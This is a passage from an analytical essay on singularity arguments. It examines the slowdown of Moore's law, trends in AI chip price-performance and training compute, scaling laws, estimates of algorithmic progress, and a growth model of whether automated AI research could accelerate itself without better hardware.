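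Bostrom offers the two cases only as illustrations and says many other trajectories are possible. Intelligence could rise quickly even if recalcitrance didn't keep falling. If recalcitrance fell to a tenth of its crossover level and stayed there, growth would soon be close to exponential, and intelligence would increase a thousandfold in about sixteen months, sooner than in the singular case. A brief drop wouldn't be enough, because recalcitrance would have to stay low through all ten doublings.

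## What has happened to Moore's law

Transistors are shrinking much more slowly than they used to and have stopped getting cheaper, and clock speeds levelled off about twenty years ago. Yet AI chips are still improving about as fast as Moore's law would predict. The table gives the recent record for each measure.

| Measure | Recent record |
|---|---|
| Logic transistors per unit of area, on the densest chips | About 30% more planned between late 2025 and 2029, or roughly ten years per doubling |
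| Clock speed | Roughly flat since the mid-2000s |
| Cost per transistor | No longer falling, and perhaps rising |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | Doubles about every two years |
| Calculating speed of AI chips | Doubles about every 2.3 years |
| Price-performance of AI chips | Has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023 |

Moore's law is the best-known example of accelerating progress, but none of these measures shows a lasting rise in the percentage growth rate, which is at best holding steady.

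### Transistor density

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the densest chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights that TSMC's N2 process fits 313 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 238 million for Intel's rival process and 231 million for Samsung's. TSMC's plans are therefore a good guide to how fast the highest transistor density will increase.

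TSMC's N2 process entered production in late 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), its main successor will enter production in 2028 with 23% more logic transistors in the same area, and a further version in 2029 will add about 6%. The total gain is about 30% in four years, whereas Moore's law would require a fourfold increase. New processes arrive more often than they once did, which could make up for smaller gains per process, but the gain per year has fallen too.

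Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip, which manufacturers can also raise by making chips larger or joining several together. This may be why estimates of the slowdown vary. *State of Moore's Law 2025* (2025), a blog post, puts the doubling time at three or four years, much shorter than TSMC's roadmap implies for density alone.

TSMC used to dispute that there was a slowdown. In 2019 it published *Moore's Law is not Dead*, which argued that density was the right measure. By that measure, TSMC's own roadmap is now some of the best evidence that progress has slowed. Fortune (2026) reports that many people in the industry agree there is a slowdown, including He Tingbo of the Chinese company Huawei. But Huawei's own progress stalled after the United States imposed export controls on it, so its experience is better evidence of the effects of politics than of the limits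 of chips.

### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

Clock speed rose for decades because smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. The power a transistor uses to switch is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by a given amount), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches.

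If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor, its capacitance halves, it can run at half the voltage, and it can switch twice as often. Its power use is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage times the switching frequency, so it falls to ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter of what it was. Engineers could therefore fit four times as many transistors into the same area without using more power.

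This depended on lowering the voltage each time. By the mid-2000s, engineers could hardly lower it further, because a transistor designed for a very low voltage never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it rises steeply as the voltage falls. If the voltage stays the same, the small transistor uses as much power as the large one (½ × 1 × 2 = 1), and the chip uses four times as much power per unit of area. Even at the same clock speed, power per unit of area still doubles.

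Designers stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s because chips would have overheated. Processors then ran at three or four billion cycles a second, and most of today's run at similar speeds. Since then, as TSMC explains, gains in computing performance have come mainly from better chip designs and from splitting work among more processing cores.

This matters for the speed explosion, in which Solomonoff's designers think twice as fast after each doubling. Doubling the number of cores lets twice as many designers work at once, but they may not finish a chip in half the time. Each designer thinks faster only if the steps of its thinking can run in parallel.

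### Cost per transistor

Moore's 1965 article was about cost, and the law has fared worst by that measure. Hutcheson (2025), who had championed the law for more than forty years, declared it dead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*. His reason is that the cost of a given area of silicon wafer is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* gives an example in which inflation of 4% a year raises costs by 8.2% over two years while density rises by only 7%, so each transistor becomes more expensive in cash terms. After adjusting for inflation, though, the transistor would be slightly cheaper, so the argument holds only if wafers also become more expensive in real terms.

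Transistors have probably stopped getting cheaper. According to the website Live in the Future, the price of a wafer rose by 50% with the newest generation of chips, while transistor density rose by about 23%, so the cost of a billion transistors rose by 22%, from $0.97 to $1.18. The site also cites data from Milind Shah, a Google engineer, in which the cost per transistor has not fallen since 2012. The two sets of figures differ on when the decline ended, and neither is exact because manufacturers keep wafer prices confidential.

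### AI chips have kept improving

The price-performance of AI chips has kept improving even though progress in transistors has stalled, so transistors aren't all that matters. The research organisation Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It found that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%.

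Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. Three years of data can't establish a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, an amount that doubled about every 1.7 years.

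Specialisation is part of the explanation. Rahman attributes the rise in speed to better manufacturing, including more transistors, and to designs made for AI (*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). Low-precision arithmetic has brought further gains, because AI models can work with shorter numbers than most scientific programs need. The Epoch AI figure of 49% doesn't count those gains, since it is based on the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers involved.

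Price-performance depends on what sellers charge. Google's TPU v6e chip offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the comparison uses what Google pays its suppliers for the TPU and what Nvidia charges its customers for the GB300. If competition reduced Nvidia's profit margins, price-performance would jump without any improvement in the technology. The measure also uses each chip's theoretical maximum speed, whereas real programs often wait for data from memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for raw calculation grew only 2.6-fold, so theoretical speeds may understate recent progress in running agents.

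Energy efficiency has also kept improving since Dennard scaling ended, though engineers now have to find the improvements in other ways. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the number of calculations per second that leading AI chips perform per watt has doubled every two years.

This record partly supports Kurzweil, who predicted that new methods would take over when shrinking transistors no longer gave large gains. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over, but so far specialised parallel chips have contributed more. The record doesn't support his claim that growth would keep speeding up. In 2001 he estimated that speed per dollar was doubling every year, but for AI chips it now doubles every 1.7 years.

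By the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 10¹⁴ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil expected a personal computer to reach by around 2020. If the amount doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the 2090s. Kurzweil expected that to happen in the mid-2040s.

### How much room is left

Names like "2-nanometre" are marketing labels and don't give the actual size of a transistor. On N2, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, or roughly 200 silicon atoms. The thinnest parts of a transistor are much closer to the limit. *State of Moore's Law 2025* puts the space left for printing at about 1.5 nanometres, or about six atoms. Such estimates depend on which part one measures, but more current leaks as the parts that control it get thinner or shorter.

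One way round this is to build upwards. TSMC is working on transistors stacked in pairs, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* reports that memory cells made this way take up about 30% less area. About 43% more of them would fit in the same space, which is roughly a year's growth at the old pace of Moore's law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks stacking whole layers of circuits could double or even quadruple transistor counts without further shrinking, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Jensen Huang Calls Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law a Breakthrough* (2026). Quadrupling would equal four years of growth at the old pace.

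Huang was commenting on Huawei's plan to stack circuits and judge progress by signal delay instead of transistor size. Huawei presents the plan as a rival to Moore's law, but Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, finds little new in it.

Stacking is difficult because more layers produce more heat, but the surface through which it escapes stays the same size. The Next Web's *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows* cites an estimate by the research firm ICwise that folding circuits into several active layers makes the heat five to ten times as concentrated. Engineers can run the layers more slowly or cool them better, but either reduces the benefit of stacking.

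If TSMC's planned gains, paired transistors, and a fourfold gain from stacking all worked and multiplied together, a chip would have about seven times as many transistors per unit of area as N2. That is fewer than three doublings, or less than six years of progress at the old pace. Engineers may think of other methods, but the ones they already know about don't seem enough to sustain decades of growth like that of 1971 to 2021.

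Cost may limit chip progress before physics does. A leading factory now costs more than $20 billion, according to *State of Moore's Law 2025*. The next generation of machines for printing circuits is so expensive that TSMC plans to do without it until at least 2029, Tom's Hardware reports, although Intel plans to start using it in 2027 or 2028. Companies can pay these prices while demand for AI chips is booming, but if each generation costs more and brings smaller improvements, eventually the next one won't be worth building.

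### The research behind each doubling

Transistor counts grew steadily until 2021, but the research needed to sustain that growth increased. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad used this figure to argue against Bostrom.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, the paper assumes a constant growth rate, with a doubling every two years. (The paper gives this as 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is 41% compounded annually.) Any slowdown in Moore's law would therefore mean that productivity has fallen more than the paper estimates.

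The number of researchers is harder to measure. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have employed, although some of the money paid for equipment. Dividing by wages also adjusts for differences in talent, because less able researchers usually earn less and so count for less.

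By this measure, research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Those 43 years contain 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more effort per year than the one before (18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14). The result depends on whose research counts:

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Extra effort for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 14% |
| Each company's spending, scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold | 10% |
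| All spending by chip companies, with conglomerates and some newer companies counting for less | 26-fold | 16% |
| Intel and AMD only, scaled by patents | 352-fold | 31% |

The last row mostly reflects the growth of two companies. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its own rise is weak evidence of how much harder the work became. More seriously, the data may miss research by early companies that have since disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise. Bloom and colleagues included several such companies to reduce the problem. Useful discoveries from other fields would have the opposite effect, because they make chip research look more productive than it was.

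The industry might also have made the same progress with less research effort. People working on a problem at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number may less than double the rate of progress. Economists write λ for the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by 1%. The main estimate assumes that λ is 1. If it were 0.75, the eighteenfold rise in effort would have amounted to only a ninefold rise in useful research, and ideas would have become harder to find at a slower rate than the main estimate suggests.

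Whatever the exact number, it is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's model, in which extra spending raises the percentage growth rate. Spending on chip research rose enormously, and computers became millions of times more powerful and helped design their successors, yet the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. The extra people and better tools seem only to have made up for the work getting harder.

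### Two readings of the eighteenfold rise

Thorstad considers the eighteenfold rise unsustainable. He adds that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended. He would be right if human researchers had to keep up the old trend, because another 43 years would take eighteen times today's effort, and the 43 years after that would take 324 times today's effort.

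Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) draw a more hopeful lesson from the same data in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, because they compare the extra research effort with how much the technology improved. The usual measure is β, which describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as a technology advances. If research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology, then steady growth requires research effort to grow β times as fast as A. Chip density grew by 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%, so β is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2.

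For the whole economy, β is about 3.1, so each time productivity doubles, doubling it again at the same pace takes almost nine times as much research effort (2^3.1 ≈ 8.6), compared with 14% more for chips. Hardware has the mildest diminishing returns of the sectors studied, except that cotton research became more productive by one measure in Bloom and colleagues' working paper.

Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year in chip research, compared with 5.3% in the economy as a whole. But it fell much less per doubling in chip research, because chips went through 21 doublings in that time while the economy's productivity went through fewer than two. The rate per doubling matters more for an intelligence explosion. If each doubling of computing power added even 20% to research effort, that would more than offset the extra difficulty of the next doubling.

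The hopeful reading relies on data that end in 2014, and density now grows much more slowly. In the technology newsletter SemiAnalysis, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) report that huge research efforts are producing small gains, and that improvements in scaling, power use and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl" (*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*). If research spending is still rising while density takes ten years to double, the current β for density must be well above 0.2. β could be lower for the price-performance of AI chips, which has kept growing. An estimate based on a technology's steadiest half-century of progress is probably too optimistic about its future.

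### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model, has grown much faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for the leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by using better chips, buying more of them and running them for longer.

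Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, or 48% for the largest models. In a separate analysis, it attributes about a third to longer training runs. That leaves roughly a quarter for better chips. The shares are approximate because they come from different sets of models, and they exclude a small contribution from keeping the chips busier.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Running twice as many chips, or the same chips for twice as long, costs about twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys about 43% more compute every year, which is close to the 49% growth in price-performance. Of the 2.3 doublings in training compute each year, about 1.8 came from extra spending and 0.5 from more compute per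 dollar.

Across the whole market for AI chips, spending has also grown faster than performance per dollar. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion of spending in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, a fivefold rise, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.3.

The three sources of growth won't last equally long. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, but a developer who spends more than about nine months on one would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing made up for it, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, but a very large data centre takes about two years to build and needs a great deal of electricity. The largest known one has the computing power of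 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects to have one equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. That is only about 2.2-fold growth a year, so developers who want to keep up the old pace may have to spread each training run over several sites.

Epoch AI thinks the current trends will probably continue through 2030, but they can't continue much longer than that. If training a leading model cost $1 billion in 2026, the same trend would bring the cost to $150 billion in 2030 and nearly $2 trillion in 2032. The largest technology companies have been raising their total investment much more slowly. It quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and early 2026, or about 60% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so training can't take a growing share of it for long. The supply of AI computing power is also growing more slowly than the amount used for training. The computing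 power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so the largest training runs use a larger share of it every year.

### What an end to Moore's law would stop

If Moore's law means that transistors shrink and get cheaper at the old pace, it has already ended, but AI chips have kept improving. They can't keep improving forever on the same transistors. Specialised designs, lower-precision arithmetic and lower profit margins can each improve price-performance a great deal, but probably not repeatedly. So we should also consider what would happen if price-performance stopped improving.

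An end to Moore's law would change little in the next few years. At current rates, training compute will grow about 625-fold in four years. If price-performance froze today and spending kept growing as it has, compute would still grow about 150-fold. If spending froze and price-performance kept improving, compute would grow only about fourfold. A stock-market crash could therefore slow the growth of computing power much more than a failure to build smaller transistors.

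A halt in hardware progress would not prevent human-level AI if such AI needs no more computing power than companies can already afford, because factories could keep making existing chips. Good's argument would be unaffected, but Kurzweil's timetable would fail and a speed explosion would not happen.

A halt in hardware progress would matter much more once spending on AI could grow no faster than the economy. With economic growth of 3% a year, the computing power that developers could afford would take about 23 years to double if price-performance stopped improving, compared with less than two years at the current rate of improvement. If human-level AI needs thousands of times more computing power than today's largest training runs, such a halt could delay it by decades.

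## How much of AI progress comes from hardware

A trend in hardware is evidence about a singularity only if better computers make AI more intelligent by enough to matter, which Thorstad doubts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, and few people would say they did. Thorstad asks anyone who would to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why a machine with more of it should be proportionately better at designing AI.

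Thorstad concludes that intelligence rises less than proportionately with hardware. Exponential growth in hardware could still produce exponential growth in intelligence, contrary to Thorstad's claim that hardware would have to grow super-exponentially. Suppose intelligence rose with the square root of computing power. If computing power doubled every two years, intelligence would double every four years, which is slower but still exponential. Hardware would have to grow super-exponentially only if the relationship were much weaker, for example if each doubling of computing power added a fixed amount of intelligence.

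### Five fields where computing power grew exponentially

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found this weaker relationship in each of five fields, where computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly in a straight line. Thorstad relies on their results.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of the variation in results that computing power explains |
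|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three to seven days ahead | Errors smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | Success rate 43 percentage points higher, after allowing for harder locations | 85% |

The protein-folding result is based on only five models. The oil result is based on one company, because the data for three others were too sparse or unreliable.

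In some of these fields, it is easy to see why progress needs so much computing power. If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Every two extra moves take a hundred times as much computation. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length, width and height of each block produces eight times as many blocks.

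### The same record on another scale

Ord replies that the chess record is a straight line only because Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points makes a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent about four times as good. If computing power had risen 33 million times, strength would have risen about 35,000 times, making the improved program a 35,000 to 1 favourite against an opponent that was once its equal. The figure therefore has a definite meaning, though it sounds almost as absurd as Thorstad's.

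Protein-folding scores and drilling success rates can't exceed 100%, and forecast errors can't fall below zero. Improvement on a scale with a limit can't look exponential for long. Ord shows how much this matters by comparing two measures of reliability. If a system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred and then one in a thousand, its reliability rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. Those gains look small and shrinking, but the average number of tasks between mistakes rises tenfold each time. If the system stopped making mistakes, that average would become infinite, while reliability would only reach 100%.

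Thorstad invites critics to suggest other measures of intelligence that show exponential growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses one, the "time horizon" tracked by the AI evaluator METR. An AI with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. This measure has grown exponentially for years. But Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would show only that an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning.

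Thorstad is right that we can't infer a trend in intelligence from a trend in hardware. But a straight line of Elo ratings doesn't show that intelligence grows slowly, and Ord's reply doesn't show that it grows exponentially. The amount of computing power it took to get from one level of performance to the next doesn't depend on the scale used to measure performance. In all five fields, developers who had stopped adding computing power would have needed much better software to keep performance improving at the same pace.

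### Whether a faster computer is a faster thinker

The philosophers Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland objected in 2012 that if a program doesn't think, a faster computer only makes it finish the same work sooner. A payroll program, for example, would be no more intelligent on a computer a million times as fast.

This is a good reason not to treat Moore's law as a trend in intelligence. It also applies to the speed explosion, which can't begin until there are programs able to design chips. But extra computing power can make a program's answers better as well as faster. A chess program that examines more positions in the time available chooses better moves. Developers of language models use extra computing power to train larger neural networks on more text, which gives them a different and more capable program. Whether any of these programs thinks doesn't matter here, because an intelligence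 explosion requires only that they can design AI.

### What scaling laws measure

Scaling laws describe how much a neural network improves with more training. The usual measure is "loss", which is lower when a language model predicts text better. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody could predict every word of a text. The rest falls as training compute rises:

avoidable loss = B × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and B and α are constants that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found an α of 0.093 for a modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's leading language models. At that value, ten times the compute reduces avoidable loss by about 19%, and halving the loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had found an α of 0.154 in 2022 using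 different data, and at that value halving the avoidable loss would take about 90 times the compute.

Thorstad cites scaling laws as further evidence that returns fall short of what Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires. They do show diminishing returns in loss, but loss is another scale with a limit, and a small reduction in it may make a large difference to what a model can do. Developers can use scaling laws to predict how much compute they need to reach a given loss, but not how intelligent the resulting model will be.

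A scaling law also holds only for a particular training method. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with less compute.

### Deep Blue and Deep Junior

Chess shows how much difference software can make. IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Six years later, a program called Deep Junior drew a match with Kasparov using about a hundredth of Deep Blue's computing power, according to Muehlhauser and Salamon.

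At the rate that Thompson and colleagues found, needing a hundredth of the computing power is equivalent to gaining about 480 Elo points, or 80 a year. Chess programs gained only about 38 points a year on average between 1957 and 2019, from hardware and software together, so Deep Junior may be an unusually favourable example. Thompson and colleagues cite another example, a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. Ordinary computers were therefore powerful enough for world-class chess three years before Deep Blue won, but the necessary software didn't exist yet.

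This is hard to reconcile with the finding that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance. The likely reason is that newer programs had both faster hardware and better software, so a calculation that includes only computing power also counts the effect of the software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for computing power implicitly include the new algorithms needed to use it. In Go, where computing power explains only 49% of the variation, a new search method introduced in 2006 brought a large improvement.

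### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls. The best-known estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli, they found in 2024 that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard had halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

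Later estimates differ even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for models that match the capabilities of earlier ones with less compute. Genewein and colleagues report its result as a gain in efficiency of about sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

Researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites two well-known figures. The efficiency of training image-recognition programs doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and the price of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. According to the paper, the two are not directly comparable, because prices also fall when chips improve, when sellers accept lower profits, or when developers spend more on training a small model to make it cheap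 to run. Tadepalli cites price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for a fixed level of capability, but attributes only about a threefold fall to algorithms.

Developers also differ in how efficiently they train models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for the same capability could differ by a factor of up to 61. The difference between two models may therefore depend more on who made them than on when they were made. The developers who use the most compute may also have the best algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce Ho and colleagues' total by a factor of about ten.

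### Why scale changes the answer

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the progress, which earlier work had estimated at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They replaced a small transformer's newer components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times they would have gotten by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for inventions they hadn't tested, such as better training data, the total was less than 100-fold.

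They found most of the missing progress by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The LSTM had an α of only 0.067, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, and they estimate it was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute used in 2017. At 2023 amounts, they estimate that an early transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data, which developers adopted from 2022, added another factor of 3.7. Inventions that help equally at every scale added a factor of only 2.6.

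These factors multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, 88% of the progress depended on scale. The total is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments to training runs tens of thousands of times as large. If the gap between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000.

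The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm one uses for comparison. As with Elo ratings, the same record can show exponential growth or none. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison there is no progress.

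### How much comes from better chips

Better algorithms have much the same effect as more hardware, so researchers multiply the gains from the two to get "effective compute". Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. Training compute contributes about 2.3 doublings a year to this growth, 1.8 from extra spending and 0.5 from more compute per dollar. The table adds five estimates of algorithmic progress to these figures.

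| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result | Better algorithms | More spending | More compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, counting only gains that don't depend on scale) | 5% | 74% | 21% |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, all gains) | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| 2.7-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 38% | 48% | 14% |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 53% | 37% | 10% |
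| 60-fold (highest estimate in *The Closing Window*) | 72% | 22% | 6% |

Better and cheaper chips account for at most about a fifth of the growth. If "hardware" means all the computing power developers use, its share is between a quarter and almost all of the growth. These shares are rough because the estimates cover different periods and kinds of model.

Other methods of dividing the credit also give a wide range. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to software, with a range from 31% to 71%. According to Tadepalli, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) implies a software share of 52% on an index that combines many tests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that compute at the frontier had grown almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry had raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Shared algorithms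 therefore account for about 19% of the combined doublings, but this figure leaves out methods that individual developers keep to themselves.

### Whether algorithmic gains depend on growing compute

All these divisions of credit assume that compute and algorithms contribute separately. If better algorithms pay off only at large scale, they don't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

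capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose A, the quality of the algorithms, is 200 and T, training compute, is 100. Capability is then 100 × 100, or 10,000, and improving the algorithms wouldn't raise it. If compute doubles to 200, capability quadruples to 200 × 200, or 40,000, even though the algorithms haven't changed. Anyone who measured algorithmic progress in the usual way, by dividing capability by compute, would conclude that the algorithms had become twice as good.

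Gundlach and colleagues suspect that compute may have driven much of the apparent progress in algorithms. They estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold for developers with little compute, over a period in which Moore's law would have given a 32-fold improvement. They add that a shortage of compute could make new algorithms harder to discover as well as less useful, since one that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

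If compute had stopped growing, however, algorithms might have improved in other ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms for large-scale training because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed supply, they might have concentrated on methods that save compute at the scale they already had. We can't tell from the historical record how well they would have done, because compute grew throughout the period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't test whether progress depends on scale, because it had too few suitable models at different scales.

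The 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale is therefore a poor forecast of what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. It also excludes gains they cite of up to threefold from better training data and about 1.7-fold from better ways of dividing text into units. Including both would raise the total to about 13-fold, and the annual rate from 9% to 26%. Their study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. They cite an estimate that this training improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though such models cost much more to run.

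If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, the growth of compute has contributed more to AI than the table suggests, because it also made the new algorithms worth using. But that contribution would still come mainly from larger budgets and only partly from better chips.

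## Whether AI research can speed itself up without more hardware

A singularity without Moore's law would have to come from better software on a fixed stock of chips. "Software" here means everything in an AI system except the hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data. If AI did all the software research, each improvement might come sooner than the last, or improvements might become so hard to find that progress slowed.

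The chips that companies already own could run many automated researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day, so these computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a less favourable case, in which the first such AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

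### When better software makes progress accelerate

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, R is the research effort at a given time, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. As with chips, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δR^λ A^(−β). If β is above zero and R stays the same, this rate falls as the software improves.

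When AI does all the research, the number of researchers doesn't stay the same. An improvement that halves the computation each AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so R is proportional to A. Putting a multiple of A in place of R, and combining the constants into k, gives:

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with p equal to 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates when λ exceeds β. Researchers usually write the condition as r > 1, where r is λ divided by β. The condition doesn't depend on hardware trends, so progress that met it could keep accelerating after chips stopped improving.

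Suppose λ is 1. If r is 1.5, β is about 0.67 and p is 1.33, so each doubling of software quality takes about 21% less time than the last. If r is 0.8, β is 1.25 and p is 0.75, so each doubling takes about 19% longer. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

When λ is 1, r is also the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In the examples used earlier to answer Thorstad, each doubling took one and a half times or three times as much work as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7 or 0.6, respectively.

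The least certain step in this derivation is the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A. This holds if A measures how efficiently a given AI runs. But most estimates of r are based on how efficiently developers can train an AI, and developers usually use gains in training efficiency to build a more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a given rise in capability is equivalent to. For progress to accelerate, r would have to exceed 2 if doubling A raised research effort by only 41%, but only 0.5 if doubling A quadrupled the effort.

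### Estimates of r from past research

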